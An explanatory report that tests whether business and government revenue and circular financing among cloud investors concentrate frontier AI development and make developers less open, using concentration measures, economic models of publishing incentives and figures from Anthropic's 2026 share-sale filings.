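# Enterprise and Government Revenue, Concentration Among Frontier AI Developers, and Research Openness

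## The claim and how it can be tested

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. These models read and write text, code and images, and developers need great numbers of specialised chips to train them and run them for customers. Most people use these models through a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Businesses often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive an answer.

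OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all US companies, are central to the field in late 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google makes the Gemini models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began in 2021 as a breakaway group of OpenAI researchers who doubted that OpenAI was developing AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). All three companies and China's Alibaba released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

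Beyond these, it is less clear which developers belong to the group. Meta, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi all have models in the weekly rankings of Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of unnamed models. In the last week of November, Google, Meta and Anthropic held all top ten places in the general ranking, which the Chinese technology site ITHome reprinted in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The same week, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh compared model scores, revenue, valuations and computing bills in *AI* (2026) and called the frontier a "two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. Arena's votes, by contrast, record which answers people like. Both lists are valid, but the field will look more concentrated under a narrower definition of the frontier.

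Publicly traded companies must publish accounts, while private ones choose which figures to release, so ownership affects how much outsiders can learn about a developer's revenue. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI may follow as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Google and Meta also publish accounts, but these cover whole groups that earn most of their money from advertising.

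### How the developers earn money

A consumer subscription is a fixed monthly fee for an individual's use of a chatbot. Light and heavy users of a plan pay the same amount, and most people who use AI every day pay nothing, as Parekh notes.

In consumption-based sales, the customer, usually a business, pays per token, a small unit of text, code or image that the model reads or writes. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for Claude Fable 5.2, the model it released in November, according to TecAdmin. A program that reads two million tokens of a company's code and writes 100,000 tokens of corrections therefore costs $20. This revenue can grow very fast, but it can also fall away because customers can simply stop sending requests. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily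 contractual". *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts customers' freedom to leave with the company's long commitments to buy computing power.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude to businesses through the same accounts those businesses use to rent computing power. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

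Government contracts are the remaining source. An agency can buy from the developer directly or through a cloud company or contractor, so public money is not always identifiable in a developer's accounts. A government also has powers that no bank or retailer has. The US government, for example, can issue a supply-chain risk designation, which bars or limits a supplier in federal contracts.

Customers' payments do not cover all of the developers' costs, and some of the investors who make up the difference are also suppliers. In circular financing, an investor funds a developer, which then spends much of the money on that investor's chips or cloud services. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends $8 billion of it on renting that company's computers. The cloud company can book the $8 billion as sales, although no outside customer has yet paid either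 company. Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, called the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

### Recognised revenue and run rate

"Revenue" can refer to two very different numbers. Recognised revenue is the sales that a company books in a period under accounting rules and reports in securities filings. Run rate is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year, so it shows the pace of sales rather than money already booked. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that run rate is not part of US accounting standards and that companies define it differently.

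Anthropic's method is known only secondhand. Willison (2026) quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to that person, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of consumption-based sales by 13, to cover 364 days, and adds one month's subscriptions multiplied by 12. By this method, a developer with $2 billion of consumption-based sales in 28 days and $0.5 billion of monthly subscriptions would announce a run rate of $32 billion ($26 billion plus $6 billion).

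Run rate and recognised revenue can differ widely when sales grow quickly. Anthropic's run rate reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported recognised revenue of $16.3 billion for the six months to June, which doubles to only $32.6 billion for a full year. Both figures can be right, because most of the half-year's sales came in its later months. It would therefore be a mistake to judge which of two companies is larger by comparing one's run rate with the other's recognised revenue.

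Resale also complicates revenue comparisons. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer may report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost (gross reporting) or $80 of revenue (net reporting). Two developers with identical sales can appear to hold 56 and 44 percent of a market they split evenly if one reports gross and the other net. Before Anthropic's accounts became public, Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warned that the company's gross reporting inflated its headline figures relative to competitors that report net.

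### Three links in the claim

The claim at issue is that business and government money, together with the way investors fund the developers, concentrates frontier work in a few hands and makes it more secretive. It joins three statements, and each could be true while the others are false:

- (a) The customers and funders have changed. Businesses, governments, cloud companies and chip makers now supply much of the money that once came from individual subscribers and venture investors.
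- (b) This change favours a few developers over the rest.
- (c) The change makes those developers less open.

Financial accounts can settle the first statement, at least for companies that publish them. The other two are harder to test because they make causal claims. A small number of leading developers would not establish (b), since the cost of training might keep the field small even without business or government customers. A decline in published research would not establish (c) if it began before businesses became important customers, or if it was just as large at companies that earn their money from other sources.

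The third statement also does not depend on the second. A developer in a crowded market might stop publishing because a large customer wants a product that its own competitors cannot copy.

### Measuring concentration

Economists use two standard measures for statement (b). The concentration ratio is the combined market share of the few largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every firm's market share in percent.

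In a hypothetical market, four sellers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The two-firm concentration ratio is 70 percent and the four-firm ratio is 100 percent. The HHI is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. Four equal sellers would have the same four-firm ratio but an HHI of 2,500, because squaring gives large firms extra weight. A single seller has an HHI of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, about 3.3 in the first example.

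The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which review mergers, call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. They lowered the threshold in 2023 from the 2,500 set in their 2010 guidelines (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treated the 2023 guidelines as current in the third quarter of 2026. The invented market exceeds both thresholds. If its two smallest sellers merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points to 3,400, and the agencies would presume the merger illegal unless the companies could show otherwise. The presumption applies only to mergers, so a developer that reaches the same share by winning customers does not trigger it.

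The measure used to calculate shares matters as much as the formula for the concentration index. A developer with many free users and few paying ones has a large share of use and a small share of revenue, and a cheap model can process many tokens for little money. Shares of recognised revenue, run rate and tokens can therefore give three different indices for the same companies in the same month.

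### Three parts of research openness

Research openness covers three separate practices.

Publishing methods means giving enough detail about how a model works or was trained for other researchers to use the idea. A spillover is the benefit that rivals gain from such work.

Disclosing facts about a model means telling the public the sources of its training data, the computing power used to build it, its test results and its known faults. Developers usually do this in a system card, a report on capabilities, tests and safeguards that they publish with the model.

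Developers can give outsiders different degrees of access to a model. With open weights, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. With a public API, anyone can pay to use it. With restricted release, the developer offers the model, or some of its abilities, only to approved users.

Disclosure and access can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer released a model last year for anyone to download, with a single page of description, and this year publishes a two-hundred-page system card for a model it sells only to vetted customers. Disclosure has improved and access has shrunk, so whether the company has become "more open" depends on which practice is meant. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal training curves, according to a single regional news report, Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة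 تشتعل* (2026). The GPT-6.2 models the company released the same month came without downloadable weights.

### Other reasons for secrecy

Developers have reasons to withhold information that are unrelated to who pays them. Four come up often, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern in what developers withhold.

The simplest alternative explanation is that companies keep their methods secret because of rivalry, whoever their customers are. A company that publishes a better training method helps its competitors, whether it sells chat subscriptions to consumers or services to banks. If rivalry explains the secrecy, then secrecy should increase with the number and closeness of competitors, not with the share of revenue from business. The two explanations can also work together, because a company with large contracts has more to lose if it falls behind. A developer's hiding its methods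 from rivals is therefore not in itself evidence against (c), since it might have hidden less with other customers.

If misuse risk explains the limits, they should be narrower, covering what could help someone break into computers or make a weapon and little else. Anthropic's November releases fit this pattern, though not perfectly. According to TecAdmin, Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass a verification programme and, through a security product, to its enterprise customers. These access limits serve both safety and sales, and the release terms alone do not show which motivated them.

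A model can be copied by stealing its weights or through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Competitors often use distillation to copy a model's abilities cheaply, and they need only an account to do it. Fear of theft or distillation gives a developer reason to withhold weights, block suspicious users and prefer customers whose identity it knows. That preference can look just like a turn towards business customers.

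Writers, publishers and artists have sued AI developers for training models on their work. A list of training sources would help the plaintiffs' lawyers, so developers have a reason not to publish one. Copyright suits therefore account well for missing facts about data, but they do not explain why a company would withhold a safety test or limit who may buy the model.

### Which evidence bears on which link

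Company accounts are relevant to (a) because they record who paid and who invested. Government records, such as contracts and supply-chain risk designations, are also relevant to (a), and to (c) where officials influence who may use a model.

Market shares and capability rankings are relevant to (b) because they can measure how few developers lead, but they don't show why. Economic theory is relevant to both (b) and (c). It can identify the conditions under which a change of customers would produce concentration or secrecy, but it doesn't establish whether those conditions hold.

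For (c), each of the three parts of openness has its own kind of evidence. Audits, in which outside researchers score developers against a fixed list of facts to disclose, are evidence about disclosure. Publication counts are evidence about the publishing of methods, and accounts by current and former staff can add the motive, though each gives only one person's view. Release terms are evidence about access.

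Comparing developers with one another and over time can help test the causal part of (b) and (c) by showing whether those with more business revenue gained ground or became less open about their research sooner than the others. The sample is small, perhaps a dozen companies, and several of them took on business customers, released riskier models and faced copyright suits in the same few years, which makes the effects of each hard to separate.

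## Economic theory of concentration and secrecy

When customers spend more on AI overall, the market has room for more developers, which should reduce concentration. But a developer should become more secretive as its own revenue grows, because it has more to lose if rivals copy its methods.

### Why the frontier may support few firms

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several can, such as a city's water supply. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly, mainly because of its costs. Developers pay for training before a model has any customers, and Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Adapting a finished model to one customer costs far less, partly because the customer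 usually supplies the data, and answering one more question costs very little. If training costs $100 million, a developer with one million users has to recover $100 from each, while a developer with 100 million users has to recover only $1.

The same model can also serve many industries. With minor changes, a model that plans holidays can check computer code, so its developer can enter a new line of business without paying for training again. Economists call this an economy of scope. A company that trained a frontier model only for lawyers would pay nearly the full training cost but reach a fraction of the customers.

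Chips and skilled staff are scarce, so money alone may not get a newcomer to the frontier. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a Wells Fargo estimate that Nvidia controlled 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Engineers prefer to work where there are enough chips to build leading models and where they can learn from strong colleagues, so a newcomer often has to hire from the leaders and pay extra. Good engineers also find ways to train models with less computing, which adds to the leaders' advantage.

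Developers may also gain an advantage from usage, because conversations with a chatbot provide training data and a better chatbot attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra consider this advantage real but limited, since user data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite work by Gans showing that learning from data can favour firms that are behind if each additional batch of data helps much less than the one before.

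Another feedback loop arises when a developer's own staff use its models. A lab with better models can write code faster and so finish the next model sooner. Korinek and Vipra warn that this could let a leader keep extending its lead, provided that progress does not become harder too quickly. The loop also gives a developer a reason to keep its best model in-house for a time, whoever its customers are.

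### How many firms can break even

Suppose, for illustration, that each frontier developer spends $10 billion a year on training, research and staff, regardless of its sales. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after paying to serve customers, is 50 percent, so it needs $20 billion of sales to break even. If customers spend $100 billion a year and the firms split the market equally, five can break even. A sixth would reduce each firm's sales to $16.7 billion, and all six would lose money.

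The number of equal firms that a market can hold is

N = m × S ÷ F,

rounded down, where S is total annual sales, m is the gross margin and F is each firm's annual fixed cost. The table shows how the number changes.

| Scenario | Total sales | Total gross profit | Fixed cost per firm | Firms that break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion | 5 |
| Fixed cost triples | $100 billion | $50 billion | $30 billion | 1 |
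| Fixed cost and sales both triple | $300 billion | $150 billion | $30 billion | 5 |
| Prices fall 20 percent, usage unchanged | $80 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion | 3 |

When only the fixed cost triples, a firm needs $60 billion of sales to break even. Two firms with sales of $50 billion each would both lose $5 billion a year, so the market can support only one firm. The HHI rises from 2,000 to 10,000 even though customers spend as much as before.

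Annual tripling is a realistic rate of cost growth. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate by Cottier that spending on computing for frontier models grew about 3.1-fold a year over roughly 15 years. The estimate leaves out salaries, so a developer's total fixed cost may have grown more slowly. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the number of firms a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast. But the market is growing too, and they do not claim to know whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

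Spending by businesses and government agencies adds to total sales, which by itself makes room for more firms. If it doubled the market in the example to $200 billion and nothing else changed, the market would support ten firms instead of five. The spending could still concentrate the market indirectly if the leaders used it to fund larger training runs, raising the fixed cost for every company that wants to keep up, or if most of the new customers chose the same one or two suppliers.

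The example also omits outside funding. A developer that loses $5 billion a year can keep operating as long as investors or a profitable parent company cover the loss, so the market can temporarily hold more firms than the formula allows.

### Imitation, falling prices and easy switching

When Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 labs with models that outscored the original GPT-4 in the Arena rankings, then known as LMSYS. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, had reached third place 17 months after its founding. The top two models were 37 points apart, which means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 55 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the frontier was then open to new entrants, at least those with enough money. It does not show how many of them could earn back their costs.

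Laggards can catch up partly through imitation. In a leaked memo of May 2023, a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection against open-source rivals, and pointed to Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers trained on ChatGPT's answers. In response, Vipra and Korinek cite later research which found that such copies did about as well as the originals on general questions but lacked their breadth and depth. That research used small models, so it is a weak guide to what a well-funded rival could copy now. Vipra and Korinek expected a few leaders at the frontier and intense competition just behind it, and low-cost imitation of this kind would produce that pattern.

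Prices also fell quickly. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months after GPT-4's release. They describe the leading labs as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer, leaving nothing to pay for training. In the table, a 20 percent price cut reduces the market from five firms to three, because revenue falls while the cost of serving customers stays at $50 billion. Strong price competition today can therefore lead to concentration later. Korinek and Vipra compare this to the online platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies lost money for years until one or a few survivors dominated each market.

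How long the competition lasts depends partly on how easily customers can switch developers. Korinek and Vipra note that flat subscriptions discourage people from paying for a second service. A business that pays per token can split its requests between two developers at no extra charge, so the move towards consumption-based revenue should make switching easier. But businesses also build software around a particular model, and Vipra and Korinek thought it unclear how easily those businesses could move to another. Common technical standards for APIs would make moving easier. Theory does not show which effect is larger.

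### When a company publishes its methods

A company that publishes a method gives up its exclusive use, so it needs something in return, such as easier recruitment. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, distinguished two reasons for a company to let its researchers publish. Researchers may enjoy publishing and accept lower pay for the chance to do it. Publishing may also work as a "ticket of admission" that gives the company earlier access to other people's discoveries. In that case researchers are more productive and may share in the gains through higher pay.

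The saving probably varies by employee. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists and found that the pay they would require to give up publishing varied widely, and that some would give it up for nothing. Scientists who saw publishing mainly as a way to a better job asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists asked for more, which suggests that the best candidates may be the most expensive for a secretive company to hire. AI researchers may differ from life scientists on all of these points.

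Publishing can also build a company's reputation with customers, investors and regulators. It can increase demand for something else the company sells, as when a company gives away a model and charges for hosting it.

The drawback of publishing research is that rivals can benefit from it. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com, for example, benefited from discoveries that Xerox made at its Palo Alto research centre but failed to turn into products, although inventions such as the laser printer repaid Xerox's investment for a time.

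Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, describe the trade-off with a model of two firms. One firm does research, which makes its own inventions cheaper and may make its rival's cheaper too. Both firms then decide how much to invent, and finally they compete for customers. The research firm keeps adding research until

(∂Π/∂d₁)(∂d₁/∂r) − d₀(∂φ/∂r) − γ = 0.

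Here r is the amount of research, Π is the firm's profit in the product market, d₀ and d₁ are the amounts that the firm and its rival invent, φ is the firm's cost per unit of invention, and γ is the cost of one unit of research. The term with d₁ is the profit the firm loses because its rival learns from the research and invents more. The term with φ is the saving on the firm's own inventions, which is positive because φ falls as research increases.

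To test the idea, Arora and colleagues assembled data on 3,807 listed US manufacturers and about 800,000 scientific papers that the firms' employees published between 1980 and 2015. They counted citations to a company's papers in its own patents as internal use and citations in other companies' patents as spillover, giving more weight to spillover to companies that sold similar products.

Companies had a higher market value relative to their assets when they used their own science and a lower one when rivals used it. At the sample average, about 0.63 additional internal citations offset the value lost to one rival citation. Companies also published about 0.2 fewer papers a year for each additional rival citation and about 0.3 more for each additional internal citation, compared with a sample average of 19 papers a year.

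To get these estimates, Arora and colleagues used differences in research tax credits to isolate changes in rivals' patenting that were unrelated to the company's own prospects. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The estimated loss of value from rival citations is more than ten times larger with this method than with an ordinary regression, and it only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation.

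If companies published mainly to build their reputation with customers and regulators, citations by rivals should raise a company's value, because they would confirm the quality of its work. In their results, these citations were instead associated with a lower value.

These findings apply only partly to AI. The sample ends in 2015, and AI methods can spread through shared code and departing staff without appearing in any patent. Arora and colleagues also measured research by counting papers, but a frontier developer can expand its research and stop publishing at the same time, so a fall in the count could mean that a company did less research or that it published less of what it did.

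### Why growth raises the price of openness

A developer's choice about a single method can be written as a simple comparison. It gains from publishing when

B > s × G,

where B is the yearly benefit of publishing, G is the developer's yearly gross profit, and s is the share of that profit that it would lose to imitators.

Suppose that publishing a new training method would cost a developer 1 percent of its annual gross profit, but that openness would let it pay each of its 200 researchers $100,000 less a year, saving $20 million. Publishing would cost $2 million a year for a developer with a gross profit of $200 million and $170 million for one with a gross profit of $17 billion, so only the smaller developer should publish. The loss equals the savings at a gross profit of $2 billion.

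In this example, the developer becomes more secretive even though its rivals, methods and managers' opinions of open science stay the same. A dollar of gross profit from chatbot subscribers increases the developer's potential loss from openness as much as a dollar from a bank, if the subscribers and the bank are equally likely to switch to an imitator.

The effect depends on the benefit of publishing growing more slowly than gross profit. If the large developer employs 2,000 such researchers, openness saves it $200 million a year, and it should still publish. The share lost to imitators also depends on what the developer publishes. A study of how models mislead users would probably win few customers for a rival, but a cheaper way to train models could win many. A growing developer should therefore stop publishing its commercially valuable methods first and may go on publishing safety research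 for years.

Expected profits, like current ones, can give developers a reason for secrecy. Korinek and Vipra write that AI labs' norm of open publication ended after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they attribute the change to fierce competition. They cite an estimate that sales of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, were only about $3 billion in 2023. The risk of losing some of those sales to rivals that used published research can hardly explain the change, but the profits that developers hoped to earn later could.

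A company with no close rivals loses little by publishing, because its customers have no good alternative. Greater concentration could therefore make a dominant developer more open, contrary to the claim that concentration reduces openness. Secrecy can also cause concentration. Vipra and Korinek call trade secrets a growing barrier to entry, since newcomers find it harder to catch up when the leaders stop publishing. If few developers lead and all of them are secretive, it will be hard to tell whether the concentration or the secrecy came first.

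### What business and government buyers add

Businesses and governments differ from individual subscribers in what they ask for besides a good model.

The most obvious difference between business customers and ordinary chatbot users is confidentiality. A company that sends source code or patient records to a model wants the developer to keep them private. Confidentiality terms protect the customer's information and leave the developer free to publish how it trained the model. Defence and intelligence agencies are likely to be the main exception, because they may forbid a developer to describe what its model can do for them. Confidentiality terms may also reduce concentration. If a contract forbids training on the customer's data, the developer learns less from that customer than from an ordinary chatbot user, so having more users gives it less of an advantage. Some buyers may want open weights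 so that their data never leaves their own machines.

Large customers may also want a head start on their competitors. OpenAI gave some companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra point out that this gave these companies a competitive advantage. Such deals restrict access directly, whether or not there is a risk of misuse.

Security accreditation can increase concentration because much of its cost is the same for a large seller as for a small one. Some public bodies, and businesses that handle sensitive data, buy only from suppliers that have passed a security review. Vipra and Korinek similarly argue that larger companies can more easily bear the fixed costs of complying with regulation in general. Suppose that accreditation costs $100 million a year and the gross margin is 50 percent. A developer then needs $200 million of additional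 sales to cover the cost, which is 1 percent of sales for a developer that sells $20 billion a year and 50 percent for a newcomer that sells $400 million. The newcomer may avoid part of the cost if it sells through a cloud company that already has accreditation.

Customers' demand for documents and audits pushes developers to disclose more. Before a bank relies on a model, its risk managers want to know how the developer tested it, where it fails and how long the developer stores the bank's data. The developer can answer each customer privately or publish one document for everybody, which becomes the cheaper option as more customers ask the same questions. But buyers seldom need to know the training method, so a developer can publish longer system cards and fewer methods. It can also show the most sensitive test results only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, in which case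 outside researchers don't benefit from the audit.

Contract terms also affect how much a developer loses by publishing its research. A rival that copies a published method cannot quickly win a customer who has signed a three-year contract. If long contracts reduced the share of gross profit lost to imitators from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, publishing would cost the developer with $17 billion of gross profit $34 million instead of $170 million. Consumption-based sales increase the loss from publishing.

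### Predictions that separate revenue from type of customer

If revenue of any kind causes secrecy, two developers with similar gross profits and similar rivals should withhold methods to a similar degree, even if one sells to consumers and the other to businesses. If business and government customers are the cause, the second developer should publish less than the first. A developer that grows quickly on consumer subscriptions alone would be particularly useful for distinguishing these explanations, because it should become more secretive only if revenue of any kind is the cause.

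Timing can also help distinguish these causes of secrecy. Secrecy due to revenue should rise as gross profit rises, or somewhat earlier if the developer expects rapid growth. Secrecy due to customers should start around the first large contracts and be strongest in the products those contracts cover. Rivalry could cause a sudden change in secrecy when a close competitor appears, even if revenue is flat.

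Different parts of openness should also change in different ways. Growing revenue gives a developer a reason to withhold methods and weights but no obvious reason to write better documentation. Selling to businesses and governments should lead it to document its tests, security and data handling more fully, and to offer approved buyers early access or special versions. If a developer publishes less about its methods and less in its system cards as it wins business customers, demand for audits is either weak or met privately.

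Comparing groups of customers can help explain concentration. If training costs alone limit the number of developers, roughly the same companies should lead in sales to consumers, businesses and governments. If accreditation also limits the number, fewer developers should sell to government agencies than to ordinary businesses, and the gap should be smaller where agencies can buy through a cloud company.

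## Customers and funders in company accounts

Anthropic's share sale produced the most detailed public account so far of who pays a frontier developer. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, published the S-1 on 26 October and amended it on 2 November to add results up to the end of September. An outside auditor must check the annual figures in an S-1, but the quarterly figures are usually unaudited.

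### What customers paid

Anthropic's recognised revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, compared with $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Quarterly growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, when revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion.

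Most of this money came from customers who pay by use. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on the confidential draft, put 2025 revenue at about $3.8 billion from consumption and $789 million from subscriptions, making consumption 83 percent of the total. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) gives the same share for the first half of 2026, even though sales had multiplied. This split is only a rough guide to who the customers are, because a hobbyist can pay per token and a law firm can buy subscriptions for its staff.

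The customer counts are more direct evidence of business demand. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each generated at least $100,000 in revenue over the 12 months to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them generated at least $1 million, and around 250 at least $10 million. The five largest customers accounted for about 25 percent of nine-month revenue, or about $8.3 billion.

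These figures imply that large customers accounted for at least $13.4 billion or so, or 38 percent of the roughly $35 billion that Anthropic earned over those 12 months. That total is the $8.3 billion plus $10 million for each of the other 245 customers in the top group, $1 million for each of the 1,650 in the next group and $100,000 for each of the remaining 10,000. The true share must be well above 38 percent, because few customers will have spent exactly the minimum for their group.

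Much of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had. Its "net revenue retention" compares a group of customers' spending in the latest quarter with the same customers' spending a year earlier, leaving out individual subscribers. The figure was about 900 percent in September, so these customers were spending about $9 for every $1 they had spent a year earlier. Total quarterly revenue grew roughly twelvefold over the same period.

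Two unnamed customers each supplied 12 percent of revenue in 2025. No customer passed 10 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express (2026), but losing the top five could still do serious damage. Many of the largest customers have no long-term contract.

These customers may not find it easy to leave. More than half of the customers worth $100,000 or more used both Anthropic's API platform and at least one of its applications in the third quarter, up from around 30 percent at the end of 2025. A customer that relies on both has more to replace. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, polled 500 US executives, and 47 percent said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. Zapier's business is connecting different suppliers' software, so it benefits when customers worry about relying on one.

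### Sales through the cloud companies

Anthropic gets about half of its revenue through cloud companies that also compete with it. These sales made up 11 percent of revenue in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. The figure for 2026 is 48 percent, but reports disagree on the period it covers. ITPro gives it for January to September, while Hindustan Times, carrying a Bloomberg report on the public filing, gives it for the first half. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) also gives "nearly 50%" for the first half, so that is the safer reading.

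The share rose mostly between 2023 and 2025 and then levelled off. The dollar amount kept rising, from $2.16 billion in all of 2025 to about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026.

The cloud companies charge for this service, and Reuters estimated that they kept about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents of each dollar of sales. The rate may have risen since. Anthropic's fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud companies, grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If the cloud companies received all of that increase, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar.

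These fees are why OpenAI disputes Anthropic's headline revenue. Anthropic reports its cloud marketplace sales gross and counts the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost, on the grounds that Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service. According to Reuters, OpenAI has told investors and employees that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Subtracting the $2.7 billion would reduce first-half revenue by about a sixth, from $16.3 billion to $13.6 billion. That matters when comparing the two companies but does not much change how fast Anthropic appears to have grown.

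### Government agencies and rule-breakers

Government agencies supply very little of Anthropic's revenue. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, based on the confidential draft, puts agency contracts at less than 1 percent of annual revenue. Financial Express, based on the amended prospectus, puts them at under 2 percent. The two figures may cover different periods. Even 2 percent of nine-month revenue would be only about $660 million. Agencies that buy through a cloud company or a contractor may not be counted, but their spending would have to be many times the value of the direct contracts to change the conclusion. The US government has affected Anthropic far more through orders and restrictions than as a customer, and Anthropic warns investors that the effects could spread to its commercial customers.

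The first step in the claim, that the source of the money has changed, holds for businesses and cloud companies at Anthropic but hardly at all for governments. If government money has made Anthropic more secretive, the cause was something other than the amount.

Customers who break Anthropic's rules bring in more revenue than governments do. Anthropic disclosed that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from use that violated its policies or terms of service. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), citing the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti*, puts this at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion.

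Fried reports that some outside experts think much of this was distillation, and the finance newsletter OnlyCFO draws the same inference in *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). That inference calls for caution because, by Sostav's account, the total also includes unauthorised resale and use from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, such as Russia. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) points out that the November amendment did not separate these uses.

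The 7 percent figure is still relevant to the rival explanation that developers become less open because they fear copying. It is the closest thing in the accounts to a measurement of that threat, and it is an upper limit on the revenue from distillation that Anthropic has detected. Developers also have a conflict of interest, because rivals who distil a model pay for every token they take, and blocking them loses sales in the short run. Anthropic explained that it needs time to identify offenders and collects their payments in the meantime. It tightened its checks on users in August and September, and in October many Russian account holders lost access. These restrictions gave up revenue, so they are hard to explain by commercial pressure from business customers alone.

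### How the funding circulates

Amazon and Google each invest in Anthropic, supply it, resell its products and compete with it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion since 2023 and may add up to $15 billion more if certain conditions are met. Google has invested about $23 billion and has committed another $20 billion that depends on performance targets. Bloomberg calculated that Amazon owned roughly 9 percent of Anthropic in October and Google at least 6.6 percent. Amazon also held $6.2 billion of convertible notes, which are loans it could exchange for a further 11 percent stake.

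Anthropic, for its part, has promised to spend far larger sums with its suppliers. The table gives the main commitments in the October filing.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Other relationships with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $114.5 billion, through 2033 | investor, reseller, rival |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion, through April 2036 | investor, reseller, rival |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | investor, reseller, rival |
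| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | rival |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | chip supplier |

Amazon can earn from a single sale of Claude as a reseller, a computing supplier and an investor. Suppose a bank buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's cloud. At the 2025 rate, Amazon keeps $16 and passes on $84. Anthropic then pays for computing, which cost it about $59 for every $100 of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and some of that also goes to Amazon. If the sale helps to raise Anthropic's value, Amazon also gains on its Anthropic shares and notes.

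Critics call these arrangements circular financing, a description that Anthropic's accounts support better for 2025 than for 2026. In 2025, Anthropic made an operating loss of more than $8 billion, so investors' money had to cover part of its computing bill. In the first half of 2026, its operations generated $3.4 billion in cash after spending on equipment. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had not yet spent most of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding.

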